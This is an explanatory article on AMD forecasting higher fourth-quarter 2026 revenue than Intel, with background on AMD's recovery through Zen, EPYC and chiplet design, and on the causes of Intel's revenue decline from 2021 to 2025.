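# How AMD came to forecast higher quarterly revenue than Intel in late 2026

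## What has AMD forecast, and how does it compare with Intel's forecast?

On 3 November 2026, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) forecast revenue of about $17 billion for the last quarter of the year. Five days earlier, Intel had forecast $15 billion to $16 billion for the same quarter. If both forecasts are right, AMD will outsell Intel in a quarter for the first time. The two companies are the main makers of x86 processors, the chips that run most personal computers and a large part of the world's servers. Intel has long been much the bigger company, and in the mid-2010s it sold about fourteen times as much as AMD.

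x86 is an instruction set, the list of basic operations a processor can carry out (such as adding two numbers or fetching a value from memory) and the binary code for each. Intel introduced it with its 8086 processor in 1978, and AMD has made compatible chips since the 1980s. A program compiled for x86 runs on either company's processors, so a buyer of PCs or servers can switch supplier without rewriting software. This makes the two companies unusually direct competitors, but also gives them some common interests. According to *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results* (Blackwood, 2026), they worked together to make PyTorch, a software library for building AI models, run better on x86 chips.

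Both companies sell processors for PCs (AMD's are called Ryzen, Intel's Core) and for data-center servers (AMD's EPYC, Intel's Xeon). AMD also sells graphics cards, custom chips for game consoles, and Instinct AI accelerators, which are chips built to train or run AI models.

AMD and Intel differ most in who makes their chips. AMD has been "fabless" since 2009, meaning that it designs chips and pays foundries (companies that make chips to order) to produce them. Its main foundry is TSMC of Taiwan. Intel makes most of its chips in its own factories, which it also offers to outside customers. Both arrangements can lead to shortages. AMD (2026) lists among its business risks that outside manufacturers might not deliver enough chips on time, while Intel, according to Blackwood, has to increase its own output of Xeon processors to meet demand. Owning factories makes little difference to a comparison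 of revenue, though, because a processor that sells for $1,000 adds $1,000 to revenue whether the seller made it or paid TSMC to make it.

### Revenue, guidance and the two sets of accounts

Revenue is the sales a company records in a period, before subtracting costs. Guidance is management's published forecast of the company's next results, usually a range or a central figure plus or minus a margin. It doesn't include a probability that the result will fall inside the range. AMD says in its releases that it has no obligation to update a forecast unless the law requires it, so if it says nothing between November and its next results, that is only weak evidence that the forecast still stands.

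Companies also report sales and profits separately for parts of the business called segments. AMD's segments are Data Center, Client and Gaming, and Embedded (chips that go inside other equipment, such as industrial machinery), and their revenues add up to the company total. Intel's do not, because one of its segments is its factory business, Intel Foundry, whose main customer is Intel itself. Adding up Intel's segments would count many chips twice, so Intel subtracts the sales between them. In the third quarter of 2026, the foundry recorded $6.7 billion of revenue, and Intel subtracted $6.3 billion of sales between segments to get the company total.

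AMD reports its results both under US accounting rules (GAAP) and in an adjusted, non-GAAP version. Its revenue for the second quarter of 2026 was $11,536 million in both, so the choice of version doesn't affect AMD's side of the comparison with Intel. Net income was $2,297 million under GAAP and $2,760 million after adjustments. To get the adjusted figure, AMD added back $503 million of employee pay in shares and $544 million for the gradual write-down of assets acquired with other companies, removed $483 million of gains on investments, and made some smaller changes.

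### The forecasts

Intel published its forecast on 29 October with its third-quarter results. Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.51 billion and a fourth-quarter forecast of $15 billion to $16 billion. The midpoint, $15.5 billion, is about 6% below third-quarter revenue. Intel expects the slowdown in PC sales to continue. Martin's *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record* (2026) reports that Intel attributes the slowdown to a global shortage of memory chips.

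AMD's forecast followed on Tuesday 3 November. According to *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), AMD expects fourth-quarter revenue of about $17.0 billion, plus or minus 3%. That gives a range of $16.49 billion to $17.51 billion. The midpoint would be 66% above revenue in the same quarter of 2025 and 27% above revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

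These ranges do not overlap. AMD's midpoint is $1.5 billion above Intel's, and if both companies reported revenue within their ranges, AMD would lead by about $0.5 billion to $2.5 billion.

The two forecasts also cover practically the same thirteen weeks. Both companies closed their third quarter on 26 September, and IT之家's *AMD 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 61.08 亿美元，同比增长 116.29%* (2026) gives 26 December as the end of AMD's financial year.

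| Quarter | AMD revenue ($ billion) | Intel revenue ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 10.3 | 13.7 |
| Q1 2026 | 10.3 | 11.7 to 12.7 (Intel's forecast) |
| Q2 2026 | 11.5 | 16.1 |
| Q3 2026 | 13.4 | 16.5 |
| Q4 2026 (forecasts) | 16.5 to 17.5 | 15.0 to 16.0 |

All the Intel figures exclude Altera, a maker of programmable chips. Intel sold a majority stake in Altera in the third quarter of 2025 and has not counted Altera's sales since.

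Intel's quarterly revenue was $3.4 billion higher than AMD's at the end of 2025, about $4.6 billion higher in the second quarter of 2026, when Intel's sales jumped, and $3.1 billion higher in the third. The forecasts put AMD $1.5 billion ahead in the fourth, a swing of about $4.6 billion from one quarter to the next. AMD's expected growth accounts for roughly $3.6 billion of that, and Intel's expected decline for the other $1.0 billion. Even if Intel had forecast no change from its third-quarter revenue of $16.5 billion, the midpoint of AMD's forecast would be about half a billion dollars higher, although the bottom of AMD's range would only match Intel's forecast.

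Before either company published its forecast, analysts' average estimates already put AMD's fourth-quarter revenue about $0.6 billion above Intel's. The average was $15.61 billion for Intel, according to Martin, and $16.2 billion for AMD, according to Dina (2026), in *AMD expects to outsell Intel for the first time*. The midpoints of the companies' own forecasts put AMD $1.5 billion ahead. Nearly all of the increase comes from AMD forecasting more than analysts expected, since Intel's midpoint was only about $0.1 billion below analysts' average estimate.

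### How well such forecasts have held

AMD's lead over Intel exists only in forecasts, so its reliability can be judged by comparing the companies' earlier forecasts with the revenue they later reported. AMD (2025) forecast revenue of $9.6 billion for the fourth quarter of 2025. With its results for that quarter, AMD (2026) forecast $9.8 billion for the first quarter of 2026. In May, AMD (2026) forecast $11.2 billion for the second quarter, and in August it forecast $13.0 billion for the third. Each AMD forecast had a margin of plus or minus $300 million. Intel (2025) forecast $12.8 billion to $13.8 billion for the fourth quarter of 2025, and Intel later reported $13.7 billion. For the third quarter of 2026, Intel forecast $15.8 billion to $16.8 billion.

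| Company and quarter | Forecast range ($ billion) | Reported ($ billion) | Difference from midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD, Q4 2025 | 9.3 to 9.9 | 10.27 | +7.0% |
| AMD, Q1 2026 | 9.5 to 10.1 | 10.25 | +4.6% |
| AMD, Q2 2026 | 10.9 to 11.5 | 11.54 | +3.0% |
| AMD, Q3 2026 | 12.7 to 13.3 | 13.38 | +2.9% |
| Intel, Q4 2025 | 12.8 to 13.8 | 13.7 | +3.0% |
| Intel, Q3 2026 | 15.8 to 16.8 | 16.51 | +1.3% |

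AMD's revenue exceeded the top of its forecast range in all four quarters. For the first, the fourth quarter of 2025, AMD had assumed no sales to China of the Instinct MI308, an accelerator subject to US export controls, but it sold about $390 million of them there. Without those sales, revenue would have been $9.88 billion, just inside the range. In the two most recent quarters, revenue exceeded the top of the range by a small margin, less than $100 million.

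Intel's results in the table were within the forecast range and above the midpoint. Its finance chief, David Zinsner, said that revenue in the third quarter of 2026 exceeded guidance. It exceeded the midpoint of $16.3 billion but not the upper end of the range.

None of the six results was below the midpoint of its forecast. This is roughly what would happen if managements preferred to publish forecasts they were fairly sure of meeting, since investors tend to punish a miss. If each company beat its midpoint by 3% again, AMD would report about $17.5 billion and Intel about $16.0 billion, so AMD would still lead by about $1.5 billion. AMD would have to fall nearly 9% short of its own midpoint to match Intel's.

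This conclusion is a little less certain than the table suggests, for two reasons. First, AMD earned its good record in quarters that required less growth. Its revenue was flat in the first quarter of 2026, then grew 13% and 16% in the next two, and it now expects 27%. The expected increase of $3.6 billion is about twice the third quarter's. Second, the growth may arrive later than planned. *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y* (Blackwood, 2026) quotes AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, as linking the expected acceleration to rising production of Helios, AMD's rack-sized AI system, and Venice, its newest generation of server processor. A delay of a few weeks in shipping large systems could move revenue from December into January without AMD losing any orders. AMD has allowed for some of this by widening its forecast margin from $300 million to 3% of $17 billion, or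 about $510 million, though as a share of revenue the margin is about the same as a year ago.

The other reason is that Intel's sales can also change quickly. Early in 2026 Intel forecast at most $12.7 billion in revenue for the first quarter, and in the second quarter it sold $16.1 billion. To match the midpoint of AMD's forecast, Intel would now have to beat the top of its own range by $1 billion. That looks unlikely with PC demand weakening, but Intel has grown so much within a few months that it could surprise again.

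### "First time in history", and the year as a whole

AMD's guidance covers only its own revenue. Dina notes that the comparison with Intel first appeared in a 4 November Tom's Hardware article, *AMD expects to outsell Intel in Q4 for the first time*, which says the forecast would put AMD ahead of Intel "for the first time in history".

The claim is easy to support for recent years. AMD described its $9.2 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2025 as a record, so it could have outsold Intel in an earlier quarter only if Intel's revenue had been below that. Intel averaged about $13.2 billion a quarter in 2025, and its sales did not grow that year. The gap was far larger in the mid-2010s. For the companies' first decades, when both were small, the only support for the claim is Tom's Hardware's statement, though the later figures give no reason to doubt it.

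For 2026 as a whole, Intel will almost certainly still have higher revenue than AMD. AMD's revenue for the first three quarters was $35.2 billion, and the forecast $17.0 billion would bring the year to $52.2 billion, or $52.7 billion at the top of the range. A deliberately low estimate for Intel is $59.3 billion, the sum of the bottom of its first-quarter forecast ($11.7 billion), its reported revenue for the second and third quarters ($16.1 billion and $16.5 billion), and the bottom of its fourth-quarter forecast ($15.0 billion). Intel would finish the year at least $6.6 billion ahead. Even so, AMD is on course for about as much revenue in 2026 as Intel had in 2025, when Intel's revenue was $52.9 billion and AMD's was $34.6 billion.

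AMD and Intel should report their actual fourth-quarter revenue in late January or early February 2027. AMD published its results for the last quarter of 2025 on 3 February 2026, and Intel reported several days before AMD in autumn 2025 and autumn 2026.

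## How did AMD recover from near-insolvency with Zen and EPYC?

AMD's revenue in 2015 was $3.99 billion, less than a quarter of what it now forecasts for the fourth quarter of 2026 alone. The company lost $660 million that year and owed nearly three times as much as it held in cash. Its recovery began in 2017 with Zen, the design behind its Ryzen and EPYC processors. AMD's share of the x86 server processor market rose from under 1% at the end of 2017 to 35.5% in the third quarter of 2026.

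### AMD's finances in 2015

The figures below come from AMD's *10-K* (2016), the annual report it files with US regulators.

| $ million | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 5,299 | 5,506 | 3,991 |
| of which PC processors and graphics | 3,720 | 3,132 | 1,805 |
| of which servers, consoles and embedded | 1,577 | 2,374 | 2,186 |
| Research and development | 1,201 | 1,072 | 947 |
| Net loss | 83 | 403 | 660 |
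| Cash used in operations | 148 | 98 | 226 |

Most of the 2015 decline came from PCs. AMD shipped 44% fewer PC processors and graphics chips than in 2014. It blamed weak economies (especially China's), stronger competition, and PC makers who held back orders ahead of Windows 10.

At the end of the year AMD had $785 million in cash and $2,255 million of debt. It had borrowed $230 million of the debt through a bank credit line that ran until 2020. The rest was in four bond issues: $600 million due in March 2019, $450 million in August 2020, $475 million in August 2022 and $500 million in July 2024.

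A company is usually considered insolvent if it cannot pay its debts when they fall due, or if its liabilities exceed its assets. By the second test, AMD was already insolvent at the end of 2015, when its liabilities exceeded its assets by $412 million. This is weaker evidence of financial trouble than it sounds, because accounts leave out most of the value of a company's own designs and patents. Investors still saw value in the business. In June 2015, at $2.47 a share, the stock held by outsiders was worth about $1.6 billion.

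AMD's operations used $226 million of cash in 2015, and the company spent another $96 million on equipment. At that rate its cash would have lasted about 29 months, until around the middle of 2018, and its first $600 million of notes fell due in March 2019. In practice AMD would have run out sooner, because a chip company has to pay for production before its customers pay for the chips, and AMD could borrow only another $87 million from its banks. Bond investors took the danger seriously and valued AMD's notes at $1,372 million, or 68 cents on the dollar, against a face value of $2,025 million.

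"Near-insolvent" fairly describes where AMD was heading, though it was not about to miss a payment. It had perhaps two years to release a product people wanted to buy.

### Bulldozer, the debt and the factories

The speed of a processor core is roughly the number of instructions it completes per clock cycle multiplied by the number of cycles per second. Bulldozer, the design AMD introduced in 2011, completed few instructions per cycle. AMD arranged the cores in pairs that shared the circuits for fetching and decoding instructions and the unit for arithmetic on fractional numbers. This saved space, so AMD could fit more cores on a chip. It expected high clock speeds, and software that divided its work among many cores, to make up for the weaker individual core. But most PC programs of the time relied on one or two cores, and high clock speeds made the chips hot. AMD revised the design several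 times without catching up with Intel. Its sales dwindled to almost nothing in data centers, where operators pay for electricity and cooling as well as for chips.

AMD's debt dated back to its 2006 purchase of the graphics company ATI for about $5.4 billion. In April 2007 it issued $2.2 billion of convertible notes, and it did not repay the last $42 million until 2015. ATI's graphics technology later proved valuable, first in game consoles and then in AI accelerators, but in the meantime AMD had to pay interest. In 2015 that interest was $160 million, equivalent to about 70% of the cash AMD's operations used that year.

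In 2009, AMD transferred its factories to GlobalFoundries, a company it set up with an Abu Dhabi government investment fund. This spared AMD the cost of building new plants, but it had to promise to buy from GlobalFoundries, and when PC sales fell, it was committed to buying more silicon than it needed. AMD paid GlobalFoundries to waive part of the commitment, with a final installment of $200 million in early 2014. By the end of 2015, the remaining commitment was a manageable $248 million for 2016, and GlobalFoundries had delivered $185 million of that by 31 December.

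The technical restriction probably did more harm than the payments. AMD's *10-K* for 2016 still lists an obligation to buy all its processors from GlobalFoundries, with limited exceptions. Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing in nanometers (nm), and a smaller number means more transistors fit in the same area, usually with each using less power. The numbers no longer measure any part of the chip and are not exactly comparable between companies, but the gap in 2015 was large. Intel was making processors on a 14 nm process, while AMD's were on 28 nm and 32 nm.

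### What bought time

Game consoles provided AMD's steadiest income. In 2013, AMD began shipping custom chips for the PlayStation 4 and Xbox One, each combining a processor and graphics on a single piece of silicon. By early 2016, Sony and Microsoft had shipped more than 50 million consoles with AMD-designed parts (The Register, 2016). A console stays on sale for years with much the same chip, so AMD could count on orders even when its PC products sold badly, but the margins were low. The segment that included consoles made an operating profit of $215 million in 2015, while PC processors and graphics lost $502 million.

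AMD also cut costs. It reduced its workforce by about 14% under a 2012 plan, 6% under a 2014 plan and 5% under a 2015 plan, and it closed SeaMicro, a maker of compact servers that it had bought in 2012. In 2013 it sold its Austin campus for $164 million and rented it back. Research spending fell by 21% in two years, but it rose by $16 million in 2015 in the segment responsible for servers, and work on Zen, which had begun in 2012, continued.

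To raise money in 2016, AMD sold an 85% stake in its chip testing and packaging plants in Penang, Malaysia, and Suzhou, China, to Nantong Fujitsu Microelectronics, a Chinese company. The sale brought in about $320 million after taxes and costs. AMD also licensed processor technology to a joint venture with THATIC, a Chinese investment company, in a deal worth $293 million plus royalties. The venture would develop server chips for sale in China. AMD's first-quarter results, reproduced by Planet 3DNow!, include $52 million from the license, but cash still fell by $69 million to $716 million. The venture stopped being a source of new business after the US government restricted exports to the Chinese partners in 2019.

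The refinancing of September 2016 was much larger. AMD sold 115 million new shares at $6.00 each, for $690 million, and issued $805 million of convertible notes at 2.125% interest, due in 2026. It used much of the money to retire debt with interest rates of around 7%. By the end of the year, only about $200 million of the notes due in 2019 remained.

AMD could do this because its share price had more than doubled since mid-2015, largely on expectations for Zen and new graphics chips. At the June 2015 price of $2.47, AMD would have had to issue about 280 million shares to raise the same $690 million, equal to 35% of the shares then outstanding. The rescue therefore depended partly on expectations for Zen before AMD had sold any Zen processors. Console chips and asset sales kept the company going until investors were willing to provide the remaining money.

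### What Zen changed

AMD abandoned Bulldozer's shared circuits and gave each Zen core its own instruction decoder and floating-point unit. Each core also had a small store of decoded instructions, so that it did not have to decode the same ones again. It could run two streams of instructions at once and fill gaps in one with work from the other, as Intel's cores had done for years.

AMD aimed for Zen to execute 40% more instructions per cycle than its previous core, a target that Vortez repeated in early 2016. When the chips came out in March 2017, AMD put the gain at 52%. At the same clock speed, a Zen core would therefore do in one second what the previous core did in about one and a half. But the previous core was weak, and Intel's newest cores were still somewhat faster than Zen in many programs, though Zen brought AMD close enough for core count and price to matter.

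AMD's top Ryzen desktop processor had eight cores and cost $499, while Intel's eight-core desktop chip cost more than $1,000. A four-core Intel chip cost about $340. Buyers who mainly played games might still choose Intel, but AMD now offered far more for the money to those who edited video or compiled software.

EPYC followed in June. The first generation, code-named Naples, had up to 32 cores and eight memory channels, while Intel's largest mainstream server processor that summer had 28 cores and six channels. AMD's best model listed at about $4,200 and Intel's at about $10,000, though the real difference was smaller because large customers negotiate discounts. AMD's revenue rose from about $4.3 billion in 2016 to $5.3 billion in 2017, and in 2018 it made a net profit of $337 million.

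### Why several small dies can cost less than a large one

AMD could afford to offer 32 cores at such prices on a research budget of about $1 billion partly because it built Naples from four identical eight-core dies. It put them in one package and connected them with links that it calls Infinity Fabric. AMD used the same die in its desktop processors, and TechPowerUp (2017) noted that this was then the company's only processor silicon based on the Zen design. AMD could therefore pay for one design and sell it in several markets.

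Smaller dies also waste less silicon. A foundry prints a grid of dies on a round silicon wafer, usually 300 millimeters across, and charges the customer largely by the wafer. Tiny defects occur at scattered points, and in the simplest case any defect ruins the die it falls on. Yield is the fraction of dies that work. If there are on average D defects per square centimeter, a die with an area of A square centimeters has A × D defects on average. When defects fall at random, the probability that a die has none is

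yield = exp(−A × D).

Yield therefore drops quickly as dies get larger. Doubling a die's area squares the yield, so if 80% of dies work at a given area, only 64% will work at twice that area.

*Pioneering Chiplet Technology and Design* (Naffziger, Beck and colleagues, 2021), a paper by AMD engineers, compared Naples with a hypothetical single-die version. A single 32-core die would have measured 777 square millimeters. The four dies in Naples measured 213 square millimeters each, or 852 in total. The total was about 10% larger because each die needed circuits to communicate with the others. The engineers estimated that the four-die version nonetheless cost 41% less. The Next Platform quotes the main figures.

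The formula gives about the same result with 0.11 defects per square centimeter:

| | One large die | Four small dies |
|---|---|---|
| Area of each die | 7.77 cm² | 2.13 cm² |
| Dies per wafer, ignoring losses at the edge | 91 | 332 |
| Yield | exp(−0.855) = 43% | exp(−0.234) = 79% |
| Working dies per wafer | 39 | 263 |
| Complete 32-core processors per wafer | 39 | 66 |

One wafer yields 39 processors if each is a single large die and 66 if each is built from chiplets, so a chiplet processor uses 39/66, or 59%, as much silicon. AMD used its own historical defect data, but a defect density of 0.11 is plausible. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), which tests an independent cost model against AMD's designs, assumes 0.12 for a 12 nm process.

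The benefit depends on testing the dies before assembly. If AMD had packaged four untested dies and thrown away every processor with a fault, the chance that all four worked would have been exp(−0.937), or 39%, slightly worse than the 43% for the large die. Because AMD tests first, it discards one small die for a defect instead of a whole processor's worth of silicon.

Real savings were probably less than 41%. Defects tend to cluster, so several may land on the same die when one would have been enough to ruin it. This clustering improves the yield of large dies more than small ones. *Floorplet* (2023) gives a common formula that allows for it: yield = (1 + A × D/α)^(−α), where a lower α means more clustering. With α = 3, the cost ratio rises from 0.59 to 0.65. Manufacturers can also switch off a faulty core and sell the die as a cheaper model, which again helps the large die more.

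*Chiplet Actuary* reproduces AMD's die costs fairly well, but finds that on a mature 14 nm process, such as the one used for Naples, the cost of extra packaging and communication circuits offsets much of the saving. The design also reduced performance a little, because each die in Naples controlled its own share of the memory, and a core had to wait longer for data from memory attached to another die.

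With Naples, AMD may therefore have gained as much from the shared design as from the better yield. It had even more reason to use small dies in the next generation, because it moved to a process that made silicon much more expensive.

### The move to TSMC's 7-nanometer process

According to WikiChip, Lisa Su presented AMD's estimates of the cost of usable silicon, based on a 250-square-millimeter die, at a conference in 2017. Per square millimeter, 7 nm silicon cost about four times as much as 45 nm and nearly twice as much as 16 nm. AMD needed 7 nm for faster cores that used less power, but the circuits that send signals to memory and other devices shrink little, since they must still drive wires outside the chip. Tech Design Forum's *Scaling costs tip balance toward chiplets for AMD server processors* cites AMD's Sam Naffziger as saying that cores took up only 56% of the existing EPYC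 silicon.

AMD therefore split the processors in the second EPYC generation, called Rome, into dies with different functions. Up to eight small dies, made on TSMC's 7 nm process, held eight cores each. A large central die, made on an older GlobalFoundries process, handled memory and other connections. Naffziger uses "chiplet" only for dies like these, which cannot work without the others, and not for the dies in Naples, each of which could serve as a complete processor.

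Each core die measured only about 74 square millimeters. At 0.13 defects per square centimeter, the density that *Chiplet Actuary* uses for an early 7 nm process, about 91% of these dies would work. The central die also solved most of Naples's memory problem, since every core now reached memory through it.

AMD used core dies of the same design in desktop processors. Notebookcheck's *AMD says chiplet design can cut costs by more than half* reports that AMD estimated a 16-core processor made as a single 7 nm die would have cost more than twice as much as the chiplet version. For eight cores, dividing the chip saved only about 25%. The larger savings at higher core counts suit servers, which have the most cores. But AMD had to ship the older dies from New York to Asia for packaging, as AnandTech points out, and an error in placing one chiplet could ruin a whole package of working dies.

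To use TSMC, AMD had to loosen its ties to GlobalFoundries. In August 2016 it agreed to pay GlobalFoundries $100 million and gave GlobalFoundries' owner the right to buy 75 million AMD shares, in return for more freedom to order from other foundries. AMD still owed GlobalFoundries a fee on some of the wafers it bought elsewhere. In August 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing its own 7 nm process, and a new agreement in January 2019 removed the fees on chips at 7 nm and below.

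AMD said that TSMC's new process doubled the number of transistors in a given area and halved the power needed for the same performance. AMD was also fortunate in its timing. When Rome appeared in August 2019, Intel's server chips were still on 14 nm because its next process was years late. AMD had moved from behind Intel in manufacturing to ahead of it without building a factory. It is hard to say how much of this was good judgment. AMD chose TSMC and designed well for its process, but it also benefited from Intel's delays, and GlobalFoundries's withdrawal had removed the alternative to TSMC.

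### EPYC and the server market since 2017

Mercury Research, a firm that tracks processor shipments, put AMD's share of x86 server processors at 0.8% in the last quarter of 2017. The table gives Mercury's estimate for the last full quarter before each new generation arrived, except for Turin, where it gives the latest figure.

| Generation and launch | Process for the cores | Most cores | AMD's share of units |
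|---|---|---|---|
| Naples, June 2017 | GlobalFoundries 14 nm | 32 | 3.4% (Q2 2019) |
| Rome, August 2019 | TSMC 7 nm | 64 | 7.1% (Q4 2020) |
| Milan, March 2021 | TSMC 7 nm | 64 | 17.5% (Q3 2022) |
| Genoa, November 2022 | TSMC 5 nm | 96 | 24.2% (Q3 2024) |
| Turin, October 2024 | TSMC 4 nm and 3 nm | 192 | 35.5% (Q3 2026) |
| Venice, 2026 | TSMC 2 nm | 256 | too new to judge |

Rome had doubled the number of cores, and Milan kept that number and the same layout. AMD redesigned the core to do about 19% more work per cycle and let all eight cores on a die share one pool of cache, the fast memory that holds data in current use. It later sold a version with more cache stacked on top of the core dies. AMD's *Chiplets Speed Performance By Bringing Data Where It’s Needed* puts the cache at 768 megabytes per processor. The added cache mainly helped engineering simulations and similar programs,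 which repeatedly use the same large sets of data.

Genoa raised the maximum to 96 cores and moved to faster memory, with twelve channels instead of eight. Turin had one version with up to 128 full-sized cores and another with up to 192 smaller cores for cloud companies that rent out many small virtual machines. Venice, with up to 256 cores, has only begun to contribute to sales.

The 35.5% figure comes from Mercury, as reported by Lilly (2026) in *AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market*. AMD reached it while the market was growing fast, partly because of AI. Server processor shipments rose 20% in a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel reclaims overall CPU market share for the first time since 2025*.

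AMD's share of the money is higher than its share of the chips:

| Quarter | AMD's share of server units | AMD's share of server revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 25.7% | 36.4% |
| Q2 2025 | 27.2% | 41% |
| Q4 2025 | 28.8% | 41.3% |
| Q1 2026 | 33.2% | 46.2% |

The two figures for the first quarter of 2026 imply that AMD's average server chip sold for about 1.7 times as much as Intel's. Tom's Hardware's *AMD reaches 46% of server x86 CPU revenue* attributes the gap to AMD's higher prices and to the popularity of its models with many cores. Those factors explain part of the gap, but much of it comes from which chips Mercury counts. Intel's total includes many processors for networking and storage equipment, while AMD reports similar chips outside its server business.

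*AMD Hits Record x86 Market Share* (Lilly, 2026) reports that AMD had 34.5% of units in the second quarter of 2026 by Mercury's usual count. It quotes Mercury's president, Dean McCarron, as saying that the share would have been 46.4% if Mercury had compared only EPYC with Xeon SP, Intel's main data-center line. CRN's *Intel’s CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low* reports that this narrower share had grown by 2.9 points in a quarter, so it was about 43.5% in the first quarter. Comparing that with AMD's 46.2% share of revenue implies that its average price was only about 1.1 times Intel's, or a little more, since the revenue figure still includes Intel's cheaper chips. AMD therefore sells almost as many main data-center processors as Intel at fairly similar prices, although the headline figures suggest that it sells half as many at a large premium.

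### Why the share rose slowly

Two years after its launch, Naples had brought AMD less than 4% of the server market, although it offered more cores than Intel for less money. A company that runs thousands of servers has more to check before switching processors than a desktop buyer, who can try one by replacing a single machine. Server makers first spend months designing and testing machines around the chip, and customers then test those machines with their own programs. Some customers wait for a second generation before they order in volume. They had more reason to wait with AMD, because it had let its previous server line fade and they could not be sure it would keep investing in this one.

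Software caused delays too, even though both companies' processors run the same programs. Developers had tuned many of those programs for Intel's chips, which arranged cores and memory differently from EPYC. Data-center operators also like to move a running virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others) between servers without stopping it. This works between similar Intel processors but generally not between Intel and AMD, so an operator who adds AMD servers has to manage two separate groups. Where a software supplier charges by the core, a processor with more cores can add more to the software bill than it saves on hardware.

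Supply contracts and volume discounts also favor the existing supplier, because a customer who moves part of an order elsewhere may lose the discount on the rest. Such agreements remain important. CRN reported in the summer of 2026 that Intel had signed ten long-term agreements for server processors, with customers including Google.

The pace of AMD's gains fits this explanation better than one based on product competition alone. AMD gained share fastest in the Milan years, at about 1.5 percentage points a quarter, although Milan had no more cores than Rome and used the same generation of process. By then customers had seen AMD deliver three generations, and Intel's competing chip was late. Rome was the greater technical advance, but AMD gained less than four points in the year and a half before Milan replaced it. New generations still spread slowly. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent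 On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that Su said in November 2026 that Turin had become the most widely deployed EPYC generation in public clouds, two years after AMD launched it.

### Xilinx

Some of AMD's growth came from buying Xilinx, the largest maker of programmable chips, rather than from Zen. AMD completed the purchase in February 2022, paying with its own shares, then worth about $49 billion. Customers can reconfigure a programmable chip's logic after they buy it, which suits equipment that sells in small numbers or needs updating while in use, such as radio base stations and medical scanners. Intel had bought Xilinx's main rival, Altera, in 2015.

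Buying Xilinx made AMD's underlying growth look faster than it was. AMD's revenue rose by $7.2 billion in 2022, from $16.4 billion to $23.6 billion, but $4.3 billion of the increase came from its Embedded segment, which now contained most of Xilinx. That segment's revenue grew from about $0.2 billion to nearly $4.6 billion that year, but had fallen to about $3.6 billion by 2024.

The segment is still large enough to affect the comparison with Intel. Its revenue averaged about $0.9 billion a quarter in 2024, and AMD's expected lead for the fourth quarter of 2026 is $1.5 billion. AMD's total includes its programmable chips, while Intel's no longer includes Altera's. If AMD had never bought Xilinx and everything else were the same, its forecast would still be higher than Intel's, but by roughly $0.6 billion.

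## Why did Intel's sales shrink between 2021 and 2025?

Intel's revenue was nearly five times AMD's in 2021 and one and a half times AMD's in 2025. Over that period, AMD's revenue more than doubled and Intel's fell by a third. Without Intel's decline, AMD's forecast would not put it ahead. Even excluding two businesses that Intel has since sold, its revenue averaged $18.2 billion a quarter in 2021, more than the top of AMD's forecast range for the fourth quarter of 2026.

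Intel (2022) described its 2021 revenue of $79.0 billion as an all-time record. The later figures come from its annual reports, most recently its *Form 10-K* for 2025. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of making the products.

| Year | Revenue ($ billion) | Gross margin | Net income ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 79.0 | 55.4% | 19.9 |
| 2022 | 63.1 | 42.6% | 8.0 |
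| 2023 | 54.2 | 40.0% | 1.7 |
| 2024 | 53.1 | 32.7% | −18.8 |
| 2025 | 52.9 | 34.8% | −0.3 |

About 95% of the $26.2 billion decline happened in 2022 and 2023, and revenue stayed nearly level over the next two years. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Q4 earnings reveal rocky path to recovery* calls 2025 Intel's weakest year since 2010, though Intel's revenue was slightly lower in 2013, at $52.7 billion.

### Businesses sold and sales lost

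Intel's sales shrank partly because it sold its NAND business, which made the memory chips used in solid-state drives. Intel agreed in 2020 to sell the business to SK hynix of South Korea, and the first stage of the sale closed on 29 December 2021. Its accounts therefore include $4.3 billion of NAND revenue for 2021 and none for 2022.

Altera had revenue of $2.0 billion in 2021, $2.6 billion in 2022, $2.9 billion in 2023 and $1.5 billion in 2024, when customers used up chips they had stockpiled. On 12 September 2025 Intel sold 51% of Altera to the investment firm Silver Lake and stopped including Altera's revenue in its own. Intel still owns 49% and records that share of Altera's profit or loss. Intel also owns 80% of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance chips, and still counts all of Mobileye's revenue.

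Revenue in Intel's "all other" category, which had included Altera, fell from $993 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $574 million in the fourth. This suggests that Altera's sales were about $0.4 billion a quarter, and that excluding them for the last fifteen weeks of the year lowered Intel's 2025 revenue by roughly half a billion dollars. No longer counting sales from Altera and the NAND business accounts for about $4.8 billion of the decline, or a little under a fifth. If both businesses were excluded from both years, Intel's revenue would have fallen by about 29% instead of 33%.

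The rest is harder to divide up because Intel keeps moving products between segments. Its data-center revenue for 2021 is $25.8 billion, $22.7 billion or $20.8 billion, depending on the year of the filing. Intel's filing *Forward-Looking Statements* recalculates the results for 2021 to 2023 on one basis, so each business can be followed to 2023. After that, only the combined figures for the three main product groups are comparable.

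| Source of change, 2021 to 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| PC chips, to 2023 | −11.8 |
| Data-center chips, to 2023 | −8.2 |
| Network and edge chips, to 2023 | −1.9 |
| These three groups together, 2023 to 2025 | +0.9 |
| NAND memory | −4.3 |
| One-off revenue from a prepaid supply agreement in 2021 | −0.6 |
| Altera and small businesses | −1.0 |
| Mobileye | +0.5 |
| Outside foundry customers and rounding | +0.2 |
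| Total | −26.2 |

About four-fifths of the decline, $21.0 billion, therefore came from Intel's main products.

### The end of the PC boom, and the loss of Apple

Intel's annual revenue from laptop chips alone fell by $8.5 billion between 2021 and 2023. Households and schools had bought laptops during the pandemic for working and studying at home, so they did not need new ones soon. Worldwide PC sales fell from roughly 350 million in 2021 to 260 million in 2023, about the same as before the pandemic.

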